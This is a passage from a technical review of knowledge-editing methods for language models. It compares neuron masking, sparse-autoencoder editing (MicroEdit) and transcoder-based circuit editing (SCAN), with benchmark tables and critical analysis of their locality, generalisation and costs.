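The mask may also weaken AlphaEdit's protection, because the projection guarantees only that the whole update leaves preserved outputs unchanged. Suppose an update adds 1 to one neuron's output and −1 to another's, so that the changes cancel for a preserved key that activates both equally. If the mask removes the second change, the output for that key changes by 1. NMKE's description suggests that it applies the mask after the projection. If so, the update is smaller, but part of the guarantee is lost.

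NMKE took about as long per edit as AlphaEdit when it used its fastest scoring method (22.3 seconds compared with 22.2). With the log-probability score, it took 30.4 seconds.

### One neuron, several concepts

Even with a perfect mask, changing a neuron for one concept can affect others, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Models can develop such neurons because they have more concepts to represent than neurons, and most concepts are irrelevant to most texts. Suppose a model has two neurons to represent three concepts. It can use neuron 1 for bananas, neuron 2 for astronomy and both together for football. Changing neuron 1's output to correct a fact about bananas will then also change the model's answers about football.

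Wang and colleagues looked for this overlap in Llama 3 by comparing the active neurons for ten randomly selected statements. They found up to 18% overlap between unrelated statements, such as "Bananas contain high amounts of potassium" and one about the Sun in geocentric models. The overlap is a reason for caution, but some of the shared neurons may respond to grammar or to features of almost any English sentence rather than encode facts about both subjects.

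A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites one of the model's hidden states in terms of a much larger set of features and then reconstructs the original state from them:

$$f = \text{TopK}(zW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = fW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state, and $f$ contains the activations of the features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and each active feature adds its decoder vector to the reconstruction $\hat z$. Training makes $\hat z$ as close to $z$ as possible.

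Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, it works better with one for each common pattern. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could learn one for neuron 1 alone, one for neuron 2 alone and one for both together. An editor could then change the banana feature without affecting football. But the training only rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, so it doesn't guarantee that each feature corresponds to one concept, let alone one fact.

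*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares features with neurons and reports that features influence the expression of facts more strongly and differ more clearly between related and unrelated facts. Features also worked better for erasing private information from a model. The paper introduces a feature-based editing method, FeatureEdit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* is less favourable to features, as its title indicates, so it isn't settled how much they improve on neurons.

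### MicroEdit: changing an autoencoder's decoder

Wang and colleagues attach a ready-made sparse autoencoder to one late layer and edit the autoencoder instead of the language model. For Llama 3, they use layer 30 of 32. The autoencoder has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of entries in the stream, and 192 of them are active at each token.

To make an edit, MicroEdit runs the prompt through the model up to layer 30, where the encoder picks the active features. It then trains only the decoder vectors of those features until the model produces the new answer from the reconstructed state. Unlike FiNE's contribution score, this selection doesn't depend on the answer, because the encoder picks the features that best describe the current state.

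No autoencoder reconstructs every state accurately, so replacing $z$ with $\hat z$ for every question would itself introduce errors. A switch therefore uses $\hat z$ only if its average squared distance from $z$ over the prompt is below a threshold. Before training for the new answer, MicroEdit trains the decoder to reconstruct the edited prompt's states closely, so that edited prompts fall below the threshold and unrelated ones stay above it.

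These are the results in per cent for sequential zsRE edits to Llama 3. Before editing, the model answered 27% correctly.

| Edits | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | WISE | 61 | 57 | 100 |
| | GRACE | 90 | 39 | 100 |
| | MicroEdit | 87 | 65 | 100 |
| 5,000 | WISE | 42 | 40 | 100 |
| | GRACE | 90 | 27 | 100 |
| | MicroEdit | 80 | 54 | 100 |
| 10,000 | MicroEdit | 72 | 47 | 100 |

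WISE keeps edits in a second copy of an FFN, and GRACE keeps them in a list of replacement activations. MicroEdit has the best balance of the three, but its generalisation declines steadily. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons with several meanings, which they consider nearly unavoidable in current models. Autoencoder features may share the problem, since all the edits use the same decoder. Wang and colleagues didn't include AlphaEdit in the comparison.

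MicroEdit also did well on SelfCheckGPT, a set of false sentences that GPT-3 wrote, paired with corrections from Wikipedia. After 600 edits, MicroEdit had lowered perplexity on the corrected text from 15.83 to 2.26, compared with 3.70 for WISE, and its locality stayed at 100%.

Much of the locality comes from the switch. Without it, locality after 1,000 zsRE edits was 67%, while edit success hardly changed. Raising the switch's threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 lowered locality from 97% to 73%, and lowering it to 0.35 cut edit success to 71%. When Wang and colleagues removed the TopK step, which enforces sparsity, success and generalisation both dropped to 27%, the same as before editing.

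Layer 30 is also one of the last three layers of Llama 3, which FiNE avoids because editing them made the model's text repetitive. Wang and colleagues found that late layers gave the best edits, but they didn't measure fluency. They attribute the better edits to late layers encoding facts more explicitly. A simpler explanation is that an edit so close to the output can raise the probability of the new answer's tokens almost directly.

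### SCAN: features chosen from a circuit

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a transcoder for every layer. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate an FFN's computation instead of reconstructing a state. Each one takes the FFN's input and learns to predict its output from a few active features.

To choose features, SCAN traces how the model arrives at the old answer:

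1. Record the active features in every layer and at every token.
2. Estimate how much each feature $u$ affects each later feature or output token $v$, by multiplying $u$'s activation by the gradient of $v$ with respect to it. These estimates form a matrix $A$.
3. Add up the effects along all indirect routes, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$.
4. Keep the strongest connections, and from the features that remain, select those active at the subject's last token.

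If feature 1 raises feature 2 by half a unit, and each unit of feature 2 adds 0.4 to the answer's score, the indirect effect of feature 1 is 0.2. FiNE's contribution score would not include this indirect effect.

SCAN then trains new decoder vectors for the selected features and stores them with the edit. It traces each later question in the same way and compares the question's features with the edit's using the Jaccard similarity. If the similarity is above 0.25, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old decoder outputs to the language model's FFN output. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

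Step 4 excludes general features like the ones that FiNE tends to pick. Prompts about the native languages of two Dutch speakers, Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, shared a feature in layer 19 whose top tokens were "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic". Changing it for one man could have changed the answer for the other. On Qwen3 (8B), features at the subject's last token matched 99.2% of paraphrases at this threshold and correctly did not match 93.1% of locality prompts. With all the traced features, the figures were 42.1% and 40.9%.

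The traces also fit the earlier account of recall. In Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen3, the selected features formed two groups. One was in shallow layers at the subject's last token, near where ROME edits, and the other was in middle-to-deep layers at the end of the prompt, near where FiNE edits.

This table gives CounterFact results in per cent after 1,000 sequential edits. MELO stores edits as small low-rank additions to the weights and looks up the right one for each prompt.

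| Model | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | AlphaEdit | 55.4 | 18.4 | 32.6 |
| | MELO | 69.9 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| | SCAN | 100 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| | MELO | 88.0 | 32.5 | 64.6 |
| | SCAN | 100 | 98.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| | MELO | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| | SCAN | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

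The gains are much larger than MicroEdit's, particularly in generalisation. On WikiFactDiff, which contains real changes to Wikidata between 2021 and 2023, SCAN again had 100% success in these three models. However, its locality of 89% to 90% was lower than GRACE's and MELO's.

SCAN's scores on six tests of general ability also stayed steady through 3,000 edits, whereas MEMIT's fell towards zero. SCAN never changes the model's weights, so a mathematics question gets the unedited model's answer unless it triggers an edit. The steady scores therefore mainly show that the test questions rarely trigger edits, which is weaker evidence of precise editing than it appears.

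Choosing features at the subject's last token may also bring back ROME's problem of changing other facts about the same subject. A question about where Stieltjes was born would probably share enough features with one about his native language to trigger the edit. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other people, so this error wouldn't show up in their results.

### What the learned features cost

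Both methods depend on features already trained for the model being edited. Public sets exist for many popular open models, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a less common or customised model may need a new autoencoder. The quality of that autoencoder limits the edits, because an editor can't single out a concept that has no feature of its own.

The additional networks are also large. MicroEdit's autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, each a matrix of 4,096 by about 131,000 weights. Together they have 1.1 billion weights, compared with eight billion in Llama 3. SCAN's transcoders for Llama 3.1 also have about 131,000 features in each of the model's 32 layers. If every layer has its own encoder and decoder, the transcoders have about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model.

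Neither paper gives running times. MicroEdit adds one pass through the autoencoder for each question, which should take little time. SCAN has to trace the features behind every new question, using gradients between features across the layers, before it can check whether any edit applies. A FiNE edit doesn't increase the model's size or the time it takes to answer. But no published study compares FiNE with NMKE, MicroEdit or SCAN over a long sequence of edits, so it is unknown how many edits in a row FiNE could withstand.
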